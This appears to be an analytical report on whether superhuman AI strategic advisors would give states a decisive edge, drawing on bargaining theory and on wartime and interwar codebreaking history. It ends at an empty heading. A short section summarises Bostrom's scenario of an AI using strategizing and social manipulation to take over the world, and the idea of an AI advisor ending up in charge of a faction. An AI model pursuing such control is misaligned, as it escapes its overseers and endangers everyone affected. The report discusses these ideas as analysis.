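# Strategic advantage for states that hold superhuman AI advisors over those that lack them

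## What is a superhuman strategic advisor?

A superhuman strategic advisor is a hypothetical AI system whose strategic advice is reliably better than that of the best human staff a state could assemble. Strategic advice is judgement about what is happening, what will happen, what options leaders have and which they should choose. Every government already gets such advice from diplomats, general staffs, intelligence analysts, economists and leaders' personal friends. Its quality has always varied between states, but only within limits, because all the advisors have been human. If one state had a superhuman advisor and its rival did not, the difference could go well beyond those limits. In this report, an advisory asymmetry is a situation in which one state has much better strategic advice than its rival.

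The word "reliably" matters in this definition because a system that is usually brilliant but sometimes confidently wrong would be of doubtful use to a leader who could not tell its good advice from its bad. The definition also sets a high bar by comparing the system with the best staff a state *could* assemble. The staff a government actually has is usually overworked and short of time, so a system could improve on it, and be well worth having, without being superhuman.

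### Five tasks

Strategic advice breaks down into five tasks, and a system might excel at one of them while remaining mediocre at the rest.

Assessing the situation means working out how things stand from partial and contradictory reports. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought Russia would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan won, which is strong evidence against the Russian estimate, though it does not prove the Japanese one right.

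Forecasting means attaching probabilities to events that have not happened yet: whether a coalition will survive the winter, say, or whether sanctions will hold.

Modelling the adversary means estimating what the other leadership wants, believes and fears, and how it would react to a given move. In July 1914 German leaders had reports from St Petersburg that Russia would fight rather than let Austria crush Serbia, but they misread the Russian leadership and discounted the reports. Fearon quotes a cable in which the German secretary of state, Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

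Generating and comparing options means devising courses of action and working out the consequences of each. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes one way that improving this skill could bring a sudden advantage. It defines a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a planner can reliably evaluate consequences. Some operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive but turn out badly only after a certain number of decisions. A planner who sees four decisions ahead will fall into a trap that closes at the sixth, while one who sees seven ahead can set it. Improving from five to seven would then matter far more than improving from two to four. The reasoning is sound, but the paper doesn't estimate how common such traps are outside logistics, its main example, and in politics noise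 may limit how far ahead any planner can see.

Advising on negotiation means judging what to ask for, what to concede and when to leave the talks. Much of this depends on each side's reservation point, the worst settlement it would accept rather than walk away or fight. A good advisor estimates the other side's reservation point and helps hide its client's.

In all five tasks the leaders still decide. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) explores a more radical future in which governments hand decisions to AI models that play mostly against other models. Mazarr tried out strategy scenarios on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and the results suggested that agents would trade dozens of moves a day and slide towards conflict even when they recognised the risk of escalation. He rightly calls this evidence anecdotal. Advising and deciding are also harder to separate in practice than in a definition. Mazarr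 points to signs of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand tiring and uncertain thinking to the model, and a leader who approves every recommendation unread has in effect delegated the decisions.

### Secrets, weapons and science

Claims about "AI advantage" often conflate strategic advice with the collection of secrets, autonomous weapons and AI that speeds up science. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, the dominance doctrine, which holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. In this account, the doctrine's supporters reason that AI will automate AI research, so that a small lead compounds, and that the leader will turn that lead into new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, crippling cyberattacks, drone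 swarms and very rapid growth in factory output. Hardly any of this is advice, so accepting or rejecting the doctrine doesn't settle the value of better advice alone. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes another route to national power, through productivity and growth as firms and public bodies apply AI to thousands of ordinary tasks.

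Weapons are the easiest of these to distinguish from a strategic advisor. A drone that finds its own target changes what force can do, whereas an advisor helps a state decide whether, when and against whom to use it. Pruet and colleagues similarly exclude narrow applications such as late-phase targeting from their scope.

Scientific acceleration is harder to classify, because their list of the functions of statecraft that AI may alter puts it next to situational awareness, planning and forecasting, yet its effects are different in kind. They imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so that by 2040 the field has advanced by about a century at the old pace. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles depend on being hard to find, so these advances would endanger them regardless of the quality of the rival's political advice.

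A strategic advisor judges what facts mean, whereas obtaining those facts by interception or theft is collection. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI may come to infer roughly what a cabinet said behind closed doors, without a spy or a leak. Such an inference is best counted as advice, because it comes from modelling the adversary very well using material the state already holds. Working out a rival's hidden algorithm or weapon design from first principles belongs with science, much as academic researchers independently discovered public-key cryptography after Britain's signals intelligence agency had discovered it and kept it secret.

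### From advice to outcome

Better advice affects the outcome only after leaders accept it, the state carries it out, and the opponent responds. The advantage can shrink or disappear at each step.

Leaders may distrust the advice, dislike it, or be unable to tell it from advice that merely sounds confident. Results also depend on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks the effect of AI on armed forces depends mainly on how well they assimilate it. He compares those that lag to a guest at a feast: if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". The opponent can also hide, bluff, find allies, feed the advisor false data or get an advisor of its own. Chance also affects the outcome, so a state that correctly puts its odds of winning a war at 60% still has a 40% chance of losing.

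A superior recommendation produces a superior result only if the government accepts it, the government carries it out, the opponent's response doesn't defeat it, and bad luck doesn't undo it. If each of these four conditions holds 70% of the time, independently of the others, the superior result follows about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The 70% figure is invented, and the real conditions are not independent. Better advice can also do harm if better understanding tempts a government into adventures it would otherwise have avoided, a danger that Pruet and colleagues mention.

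### How the idea reached security studies

The best-known early version of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the six "superpowers" he thought would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom treated strategizing, the capacity to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, as separate from hacking and research, a distinction that is often lost in later discussions of "AI advantage".

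Bostrom set a much higher bar than the one used here. He counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, and a system could beat any one state's best staff while falling far short of that. The strategist in his scenario was also the AI itself, pursuing its own ends. The idea of an AI as an advisor appears in the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post from the same reading group. One commenter cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a case of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Another objected that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too, since it might act as "strategic advisor" to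 one human faction in a world war and end up in charge.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that greater intelligence leads to power at all. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison, since an elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice. His point applies directly to advisors, which have power only through the people who act on their advice.

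Military readers came to the subject slowly. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Allison Berke's review essay in the US military journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, began with whether and when human-level AI would arrive, and dwelt on the difficulty of building safety into digital tools. By 2024 the US Army War College was trying an AI advisor in the classroom. Its journal, War Room (2024), reports that one participant, Barry, consulted the system while answering the class's questions, that students called this unfair, and that the pair had a "noticeable advantage". This is an impression from one seminar using 2024 systems, but it illustrates on a small scale the advantage of having an AI advisor when others do not.

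The topic became more prominent in 2025 and 2026. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal treats superintelligence as something that could transform geopolitics if current AI trends continue. Pruet and colleagues list as an open technical question what will enable AI to exceed humans at devising strategy, courses of action and negotiating tactics. They connect the answer to both better diplomacy and the possibility of decisive advantage. None of the senior officials and experts they interviewed was confident about predicting the result. Pruet and colleagues also report that AI forecasts had recently become about as accurate as those of experts, which would still fall short of the definition above.

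### The bargaining model of war

A simple model makes it easier to think about whether better advice brings peace or war, and on whose terms. Fearon asks why states sometimes fight when a peaceful agreement should leave both better off. War destroys things, so two states that could foresee its likely result should both do better by agreeing on a similar division beforehand and keeping what the fighting would have destroyed.

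In an example adapted from Fearon, with slightly different numbers, states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A, and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 50, and B will refuse any that gives A more than 70, since that would leave B less than 30. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to fighting. This set of peaceful settlements is called the bargaining range, and its two ends are the reservation points. The range is 20 wide because the two sides' costs add up to 20.

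The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that the states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but he finds this less convincing than his other explanations because states can usually add side-payments or trade one issue against another. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. That leaves two main causes of war between rational states.

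One reason rational states go to war is that they have private information and a motive to bluff. Private information means facts about a state's strength or resolve that it knows and its rival does not. Suppose A cannot tell whether B would lose 10 or only 2 by fighting. The tougher B would get 38 from war, so it would let A have no more than 62. The weaker B would let A have 70. A can safely ask for 62, or ask for 70 and risk a war that is worth 50 to it. If A thinks B is 75% likely to be the weaker type, asking for 70 brings an average of 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65, which is more than 62. A rational A therefore accepts a 25% chance of a war that neither side wanted. B cannot remove the danger by saying it is tough, because a weak B would say the same. Berlin faced this problem when it judged Russia's warnings in 1914. A state can make its claim believable by doing something a bluffer would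 be less willing to do, such as mobilising troops, but Fearon notes that such signals often work by creating a real risk of war.

If the two sides disagree about their relative strength, there may be no deal that both would accept. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6, A insists on at least 70 and B will concede at most 50. With these costs, this happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

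The other cause is a commitment problem: a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit greater strength later. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 this year to 0.9 next year. Fighting now is worth 30 to B (0.4 × 100 − 10), but fighting next year would be worth nothing (0.1 × 100 − 10), so A could then demand the entire prize. Both states would prefer to fix A's share at 60 permanently, but no authority can hold A to that. If B cares enough about the years ahead, it attacks while its chance of winning is still 0.4. This is preventive war, begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Fearon argues that the missing guarantee causes it, since a shift in power alone would leave room for a deal.

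Erik Gartzke, replying to Fearon in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that these two causes are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that which disputes turn violent is close to random. If he is right, even a superb advisor will often be unable to predict whether a particular crisis will end in fighting.

Advisors fit a little awkwardly into Fearon's model. He follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that two fully rational agents with the same information must reach the same estimate. If analysts in two capitals read the same evidence and disagree because one group handles complexity better, Fearon calls that bounded rationality, which he considers entirely plausible but sets aside. An advisory asymmetry is this kind of difference in reasoning, so the model has to be extended to include it. The range from 50 to 70 remains, since it depends on the true odds and costs, but one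 state now estimates them much better than the other.

With the odds and costs fixed, perfect advice on negotiation, one of the five tasks, can move A from 50 to at most 70. To do better, A needs advice that changes the odds or the costs. A war plan that raised A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, and that B knew about, would shift the whole range to between 60 and 80.

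## What did codebreaking gain for states at war?

Ultra was the British codename for intelligence from breaking the enemy's most important ciphers in the Second World War. It is the best-documented case of one side in a war knowing far more than the other, because historians can check which decrypted messages reached which commanders, when, and what orders followed. Like advice, it helped only when commanders believed it and could act on it.

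Much of Ultra, the intelligence Britain gained by breaking enemy ciphers, came from Enigma, an electromechanical cipher machine. The Germans changed its settings, known as the key, every day. Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. Hinsley (1993), in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, recalled that the Germans at one time used about fifty Enigma keys at once, and that work on each began again at midnight. Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 in early 1944. They built machines to search for the settings, exploited German operators' mistakes and depended on captured material. Hinsley (1992), in an earlier lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, dated Ultra's first contributions to the spring of 1941, eighteen months into the war,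 and found no substance in claims that it had helped in the Battle of Britain.

### The Atlantic convoys

Britain depended on merchant ships to bring supplies across the Atlantic, and German submarines, the U-boats, hunted those ships in packs. The U-boats often radioed their positions to headquarters in the Enigma cipher. From June 1941 Bletchley read this traffic with little delay, and the British used it mainly to steer convoys away from the U-boats. One morning that October, Bletchley passed on the positions of four U-boats that threatened convoy SC48, and within three hours the convoy had orders to change course. Three days later the convoy lost three ships when it met by chance another U-boat, whose instructions the codebreakers had read 26 hours too late.

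According to Hinsley, U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941, but averaged only 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year, even though more of them were at sea. He cites a calculation that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. The drop in the monthly rate accounts for about 970,000 tons over six months, so roughly a third of the estimated saving depends on an assumption about what the additional U-boats would have sunk. Germany also moved 21 U-boats from the Atlantic to the Mediterranean in those six months. Hinsley also credits this move to Ultra, because decrypts had helped the British sink so many Axis supply ships in the Mediterranean that Germany had to respond.

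In *Enigma*, the economist Jens Oehlen (2025) is more sceptical about the gains in 1941. He sees no dramatic fall in monthly sinkings when the codebreakers first read U-boat traffic, and suggests that the Allies were still learning to use the intelligence. His estimates start in December 1942, so they can't settle the disagreement, but they are the best evidence there is for the rest of the war. He digitised 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages and compared U-boats that had just given away their positions with others on patrol that had not done so for at least five days. Over the next five days, the exposed boats sank about 80% fewer merchant ships than they otherwise would have.

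U-boats chose when to send messages, which could distort the comparison, but the result held when Oehlen left out messages that mentioned convoys. As another check, he compared odd and even calendar days. The Germans changed the inner settings of naval Enigma only on odd days, so the key was easier to find on even ones. In 1944–45 the codebreakers found it about eight hours sooner on even days, and U-boats hit 23% fewer Allied ships on those days. He concludes from his simulations that Ultra prevented the loss of 421 merchant ships between December 1942 and the end of the war, or 40% of the losses that would otherwise have occurred.

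Steering convoys around U-boats stopped working in March 1943, when there were too many to avoid, and the Allies had to fight them. In the US Navy study *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication*, Behrens (1954) counted 48 ships sunk and 6 U-boats lost in the North Atlantic that March. In May, the U-boats sank 19 ships and lost 34 boats. Hinsley says this victory would have been impossible without long-range aircraft, better radar, direction-finding equipment and escort carriers. He thinks Ultra made the victory complete by helping the Allies get the most out of them.

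### Crete, North Africa and Midway

In May 1941 decrypts gave the British full and timely details of the German plan to attack Crete from the air, but they still lost the island. Hinsley thinks the decrypts allowed the defenders to inflict ruinous losses on the Germans. People at Bletchley felt that commanders had wasted their work, though by 1993 Hinsley thought this view might have been wrong.

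Something similar happened in Egypt the next year. From 17 August 1942 the British knew the exact plan and approximate date of the next offensive by Erwin Rommel, the German commander in North Africa. At Alam Halfa, Rommel gave up after two days because his supplies were failing, not because the British had defeated him in the field. British attacks on shipping, again guided by Ultra, had destroyed 41% of the fuel sent to him in the second half of August. Knowing where his tankers were was more useful than knowing his battle plan. At Alamein in October the British had about five times as many tanks and aircraft as Rommel, and Hinsley considers that superiority more important than Ultra. He wonders how the British still failed to cut off Rommel's retreat when they had a continuous stream of decrypts.

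Ultra mattered more in North Africa a few months earlier, when the British were losing. Rommel had beaten them at Gazala and driven them back into Egypt. Claude Auchinleck, the British commander, believed that without Ultra "Rommel would certainly have got through to Cairo", and Hinsley's analysis of how the British used the decrypts in June and July supports him. Good intelligence matters more to an army that is barely holding its line than to one with a fivefold superiority, provided the weaker army has just enough strength to use what it learns.

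Before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, American codebreakers learned that Japan was about to attack Midway, an atoll in the central Pacific. The US Navy, the weaker side after Pearl Harbor, sent its three available carriers to lie in wait. The Christian Science Monitor's *007 is cool, but overrated* notes that the battle took place only because of this intelligence. Foreknowledge put the carriers in roughly the right part of the ocean, but the Americans still had to find the enemy fleet, press their attacks despite terrible losses among the torpedo bombers, and get lucky. Dive-bombers from the carrier *Enterprise* found empty sea where they expected the Japanese, then located them by following the course of a lone destroyer. American aircraft wrecked three Japanese carriers in about five minutes. Raymond Carr, reviewing a book on wartime intelligence by the military historian John Keegan,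 writes that the battle could have gone either way. He adds that the Japanese admiral, Yamamoto, expected American industrial power to win the war eventually, so Midway brought victory sooner.

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies' list of 58 German divisions in the west was right in all but two important respects. They did not know exactly where near Caen the 21st Panzer Division was, and Hinsley considers this the decisive reason they failed to take the town in the first two days. They also missed a good infantry division on the coast, which held up the advance from two of the beaches. The damage from these two errors suggests that the landings might have gone much worse if the Allies had made ten or twenty.

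### What the Axis could read

Both sides broke ciphers. According to Keegan's *The Battle of the Atlantic* (2007), the B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, was reading up to 30% of British naval transmissions by April 1940. In December 1942 it read 80% of the messages in the cipher the Allies used for Atlantic convoys. Early in 1943 it sometimes had orders to convoys ten or twenty hours before the convoys carried them out. The leak lasted until June 1943, when the Allies introduced a new cipher.

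In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to a harder version of Enigma, and the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park could not read their traffic again until December. The Germans therefore had the advantage in the Atlantic for most of that year, and in June, July and August the Allies lost more than a hundred ships a month. America's entry into the war also contributed to these losses, because it gave the U-boats a long coastline of poorly protected shipping to attack. On land, the Germans read the cipher of the US military attaché in Cairo from January to June 1942, while Rommel drove the British back to Gazala and beat them there.

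Behrens tried to measure the value of the B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service. He assumed that the number of convoys the U-boats found would equal Q × T × N/A, where Q is the area that one U-boat effectively searched in a day, T the number of days that U-boats spent on patrol, N the average number of convoys at sea and A the area of ocean. For ordinary convoys, Q was 1,900 square miles. For the 39 convoys, out of 266, that the German war diary listed as revealed by decrypts, it was 3,950, so decrypts roughly doubled the chance of finding a convoy. If Q had been 1,900 for every convoy, the U-boats would have found 78 convoys instead of 91, and at the usual rate of loss they would have sunk about 200 ships instead of 263.

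This estimate of some 60 ships is fragile. The Germans concentrated their U-boats on convoys they had read about, which left fewer to find the others and so lowered the figure of 1,900. In late 1942, when they had hardly any such information, Q for ordinary convoys was 2,500. With that value, the same formula gives about 103 convoys found, more than the U-boats found with the help of decrypts. But 2,500 is probably too high for the later months, because the Allies had by then varied their routes and strengthened their air patrols.

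### Using a secret without losing it

A state that acts on secret intelligence risks revealing that it has it. If the Germans had concluded that the Allies were reading Enigma, they could have made it secure, which Hinsley thought would have been "not easy but not impossible". So before attacking a supply ship in the Mediterranean, the British sent an aircraft or submarine to sight it and transmit a signal that the enemy could intercept. The Axis concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25. In the Atlantic, the British spread a rumour about miraculous long-range radar. German investigators examined Enigma more than once and always judged it secure.

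Oehlen models the problem as a game in two rounds. The Allies decide how much of their knowledge from decrypts to use. The Germans see the results, which depend partly on chance, and pay for better ciphers if the Allies seem to be doing too well. The Allies do best by holding back in the first round, especially where the Germans can measure the results most accurately. German headquarters knew exactly how many U-boats it had lost but could only guess how many merchant ships it ought to have sunk. The model therefore predicts that the Allies would use decrypts freely to reroute convoys but sparingly to attack U-boats.

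The data look much like this. A U-boat that had revealed its position was only 1.1 percentage points less likely to survive the next five days, or about one extra sinking for every ninety messages. Nearly all the extra losses were among U-boats with more successful commanders. Oehlen accepts that the Allies may also have sunk so few because the decrypts came too late, no ships or aircraft were near enough, or attacks failed. His simulations suggest that about 80 more merchant ships would have survived if the Allies had pursued every U-boat as decisively as those with the better commanders. That is a moderate loss for keeping the secret, compared with the 421 ships that Ultra saved.

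Secrecy had other drawbacks. Britain sent the Soviet Union only disguised summaries, partly because it knew from Enigma that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers. Secrecy also kept useful facts from the Allies' own analysts. The US Navy's Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1953) explains that wartime analysts had worked out the forces needed to hunt submarines from the air without knowing which hunts had begun with a decrypt.

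### How much did Ultra shorten the war?

Hinsley gave different estimates of how much longer the war would have lasted without Ultra. According to Langhorne (2017), in *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, he thought it would certainly have lasted another year, and perhaps two. In the 1993 talk he said at least two years and probably four, then, a little later, two, perhaps three, possibly four. The 1992 lecture gives no total but explains the reasoning most fully.

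In Hinsley's scenario of the war without Allied codebreaking, Rommel takes Egypt in the summer of 1942 and Malta falls too. Reconquering North Africa then takes at least a year longer than it did, which rules out a landing in France in 1944. If the Allies instead abandon the Mediterranean and prepare to invade France directly, U-boats that were not held in check in 1941 or crippled in 1943 prevent them from moving enough men and supplies across the Atlantic in time. By 1945 Germany has finished its coastal defences, is bombarding Britain with V-weapons, and has jet aircraft and far better U-boats. Hinsley concludes that the invasion might well have had to wait until 1946. If the fighting after that took about a year, as it did in reality, the war in Europe would have ended in 1947, two years later than it did. A four-year delay would require a much slower advance.

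Each step is plausible, but the total depends on all of them and on the assumption that the Allies would not have found another remedy, such as moving ships and aircraft from the Pacific. Hinsley considered that possibility and thought it would not have helped enough. He also declined to say what the Soviet army would have done in the meantime. The atomic bomb is a bigger difficulty. The United States had it by August 1945, three months after Germany's actual surrender, and when a questioner raised this in 1993, Hinsley agreed that the chances of its use against Germany would have been "quite high". He regarded this as speculation beyond the limits of proper counterfactual history. That is a fair rule for a historian, but it is hard to believe that the war would have lasted until 1947 or 1949 without the United States using the bomb. Hinsley also removes Ultra while leaving the B-Dienst in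 place, which makes Ultra look more valuable than it would if he removed codebreaking on both sides.

Keegan thinks the Allies could have won the Battle of the Atlantic without codebreakers, though he grants that they helped greatly. He cites the historian Clay Blair's finding that U-boats sank only 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys. This is good evidence that Britain was not about to starve, but weaker evidence that the Allies could have done without Ultra, because many of those convoys arrived safely after decrypts had helped steer them clear of the U-boats. Keegan's wider claim is that force and willpower decide wars and that foreknowledge is marginal. In *Intelligence in War*, a review for the CIA's journal, Warner replies that Keegan is attacking a view no working historian of intelligence holds. A harsher review, the Los Angeles Times' *A fight between spies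 and might* (2004), finds his argument least convincing on the Atlantic, where the whole problem for both sides was finding or avoiding a few vessels in an immense ocean.

John Ferris, who wrote the official history of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, takes a middle position. In the BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* he says that Bletchley hastened victory, though perhaps not by as much as some have claimed, and that "intelligence never wins a war on its own". Yet he also doubts that Britain could have won the Falklands War of 1982 without GCHQ, which was reading Argentine orders within hours. These opinions are consistent, because Britain fought the Falklands War with a small force far from home, whereas by 1942 the Allies had much greater resources than Germany and were likely to win in the end. Hinsley thought so too, and said that Ultra had not won the war. He and the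 sceptics disagree about how much longer the war would have lasted without it. One more year seems defensible, but four would have required too many things to go wrong for the Allies at once.

### Facts and judgement

Ultra is an imperfect guide to the value of an advisor because it supplied facts, and people still had to decide what to do about them. In early 1941, the British Cabinet had excellent information about the threat to Greece but, on Hinsley's reading, drew the wrong conclusion from it and sent troops. Gilbert (2010), in *Churchill and Intelligence*, says the Cabinet would not have agreed to help Greece without the Enigma decrypts. Hinsley says the same decrypts, which revealed the scale of the German build-up, might have shown that no force Britain could spare would stop the attack. Germany overran Greece that April.

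Other governments made worse use of intelligence. Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of the 1941 German invasion as British provocations, and Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor although American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic traffic. Ultra was plentiful in the last nine months of the war, but Hinsley thinks that if the Allies had considered it more carefully, they might have avoided the defeat at Arnhem and the surprise German offensive in the Ardennes. A better advisor could have helped in all these cases. It could have helped less in Crete, unless it had found a better way to use the troops already there.

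Rodger Winn, a former lawyer who ran the Admiralty's Submarine Tracking Room, was the nearest thing to an advisor in the Atlantic war. According to Naval Gazing (2018), he believed he could predict each U-boat's next move from its position, history and signals. He could do some of this even when Bletchley was not reading the messages, because their length and structure revealed a good deal. His skill was therefore less vulnerable to a change of cipher than the decrypts were. Within a day in February 1942, such a change left Bletchley unable to read the U-boat traffic.

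An advisor's judgement, however, is harder to verify than an intercepted order. A commander who reads the enemy's own orders has strong reason to believe them, and can often send an aircraft to check. A recommendation to abandon an ally or call a bluff comes with no such evidence, and the leader may never find out whether the alternative would have been better. Such decisions are also made at a level of war that the debate over Ultra mostly leaves out. Warner points out that Keegan says almost nothing about intelligence for national leaders, who use it in peace and war to understand and influence what foreign powers intend.

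## What did secret intelligence gain in diplomacy and trade?

Governments read each other's messages in peacetime too, usually hoping for a better bargain. This gain is harder to measure than the number of ships saved in wartime. *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (Ferris, 2015) points out that leaders often do not say how they interpreted or used intelligence, so historians have to infer its influence. They can infer most about a conference on the size of navies, because the Japanese telegrams that the Americans read have survived.

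### The Washington Naval Conference

In November 1921 the main naval powers met in Washington to halt an expensive race to build battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, could read many of the Japanese delegation's telegrams. They came from the Cipher Bureau, a New York codebreaking office that the State and War Departments secretly funded. Its head, Herbert Yardley, was a former telegraph clerk who knew no Japanese. According to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, he solved Japan's diplomatic code within five months in 1919, and he and fourteen staff produced several thousand translations during the conference. The Bureau never cost more than $50,000 a year.

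*Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) reconstructs the talks almost day by day. Hughes opened by proposing that the powers build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap 30 American, 23 British and 25 Japanese ships that were already built or under construction. This would leave the three fleets in a ratio of 10:10:6. The Japanese had arrived without a fixed position on the ratio, but within days their delegation suggested 10:7 to Tokyo, which adopted it. Hughes refused. In a telegram from that month, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he called 10:6 "essential" and also generous, since existing strength was nearer 10:5.

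On 28 November Tokyo sent its delegates instructions, which Yardley's staff decoded on 2 December. The delegates were to avoid any clash with Britain or America and press for 10:7, falling back to 10:6.5 if necessary. If that failed, they could accept 10:6, provided that Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* in place of the older *Settsu*, and that the powers reduced or froze their fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes's original plan, with neither concession, was a last resort.

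Yardley later compared this to seeing an opponent's hole card in poker. Hughes now knew the least Japan would accept, so he could hold out for 10:6 with little risk that the Japanese would walk out. On 2 December the leader of the Japanese delegation, Admiral Kato, told him that Japan needed 10:7 for its security and that the government in Tokyo supported this. Hughes stood firm, and about 10 December Tokyo gave up the demand.

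*Smaller Navies*, a press report, lists the terms of the agreement that Hughes announced on 15 December. Japan accepted 10:6 and kept the *Mutsu*, the United States kept two new battleships in return for scrapping two older ones, and the powers froze their Pacific fortifications, except in places such as Hawaii and Japan proper. Japan therefore won both concessions it had wanted in exchange for 10:6. Hughes knew that Japan might settle for less as a last resort, but he did not push it that far. He gave up little by agreeing to the freeze, because Congress was very unlikely to pay for a build-up in the Pacific.

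The final ratio gave the United States a 67% margin over Japan in capital ships, compared with 43% under a 10:7 ratio. Ferris reports that naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide whether Japan could fend off the US Navy in a war.

The codebreakers deserve only part of the credit. Ferris thinks the same ratio might have emerged anyway, because Britain and the United States both demanded it and had strong bargaining positions. The *New York Times* had guessed how far Japan would go. After talking to Japanese ministers, the American ambassador in Tokyo advised Hughes on 23 November that there was no reason to make great concessions. Kato warned Tokyo on 1 December that if the conference failed, an arms race would leave Japan with less than 60% of American strength. Markle concludes that Hughes mostly used the decrypts to confirm a plan he had already made.

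The National Security Agency (NSA), today's American codebreaking agency, gives the Bureau a little more credit in *The Black Chamber* (2021). It accepts that some translations arrived after the press had reported the same facts, but holds that the decrypts helped the Americans move Japan to its minimum position. Their likeliest effect was to strengthen Hughes's resolve. Without the decrypts he would still have asked for 10:6, but he might have settled for 10:6.5 when the talks stalled.

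### How long the gain lasted

*Naval Race* (The Harvard Crimson, November 1934) reported that Japan would soon renounce the treaty, and the limits lapsed in 1936. The American advantage had shrunk well before then. Britain and Japan built up to their limits and added many cruisers, whose number the treaty did not restrict, while the United States was unwilling to spend the money. Ferris estimates that the real ratio of the British, American and Japanese fleets shifted almost to 5:4:3. That would put the American margin over Japan at 33%, less than the 43% in capital ships that Japan had offered in 1921. The two figures cover different kinds of ship, but they suggest that the United States lost at least as much by underspending on its fleet as it had gained from codebreaking.

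Ferris also argues that Japan gained more from the treaty in naval terms than either of its rivals, because it was the weakest of the three and would have fallen much further behind in an arms race. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* similarly argues that the freeze on fortifications left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Hughes knew the least Japan would accept, but he could not tell from that whether the bargain was good for the United States.

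The State Department stopped funding the Bureau in 1929. Yardley, out of work, published the story in June 1931 as *The American Black Chamber*. Japanese newspapers serialised it, and critics attacked the foreign minister, Shidehara, who had been ambassador in Washington during the conference and had not changed the code. The Foreign Ministry asked to buy 138 copies to warn its embassies, and soon began replacing its hand ciphers with machines. That October the US Navy reported that it could no longer read Japanese naval messages, and that breaking the new systems would occupy its entire staff for at least two years. Yardley had written in 1920 that Japan might change its codes drastically if it learned of his success. The treaty survived because Japan had already signed and ratified it, but the Americans lost the ability to read Japan's next set of instructions.

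### Good information and poor bargains

Britain's codebreakers read the main codes of most great powers throughout the 1920s, but they learned little of importance about Japan's position in 1921 because Tokyo sent its key instructions directly to Washington, bypassing the cables that Britain could tap. The British were much better placed at two later naval conferences, and Ferris's account of these helps correct the story of Hughes and Yardley.

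At the Geneva naval conference of 1927, the British read American and Japanese telegrams, while Yardley gave the American delegation nothing. The conference still collapsed. Reading the other side's telegrams could not create a deal that both would accept, because Britain wanted more cruisers than any American government would pay to match, and the Americans insisted on equality at a level they could afford.

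At the London conference of 1930 the British seem to have read every delegation's messages, and no other government had anything comparable. But the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had already accepted many American demands to bring the conference about. He had agreed that Britain would scrap far more battleships and cruisers than any other country, which Ferris thinks crippled British sea power in the long run. MacDonald cared more about world disarmament than about the size of the navy, so he may not have considered this a loss. If it was a mistake, it was one of judgement, and decrypts that arrived after the concessions could do little to repair it.

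### Why decrypts did not prevent Pearl Harbor

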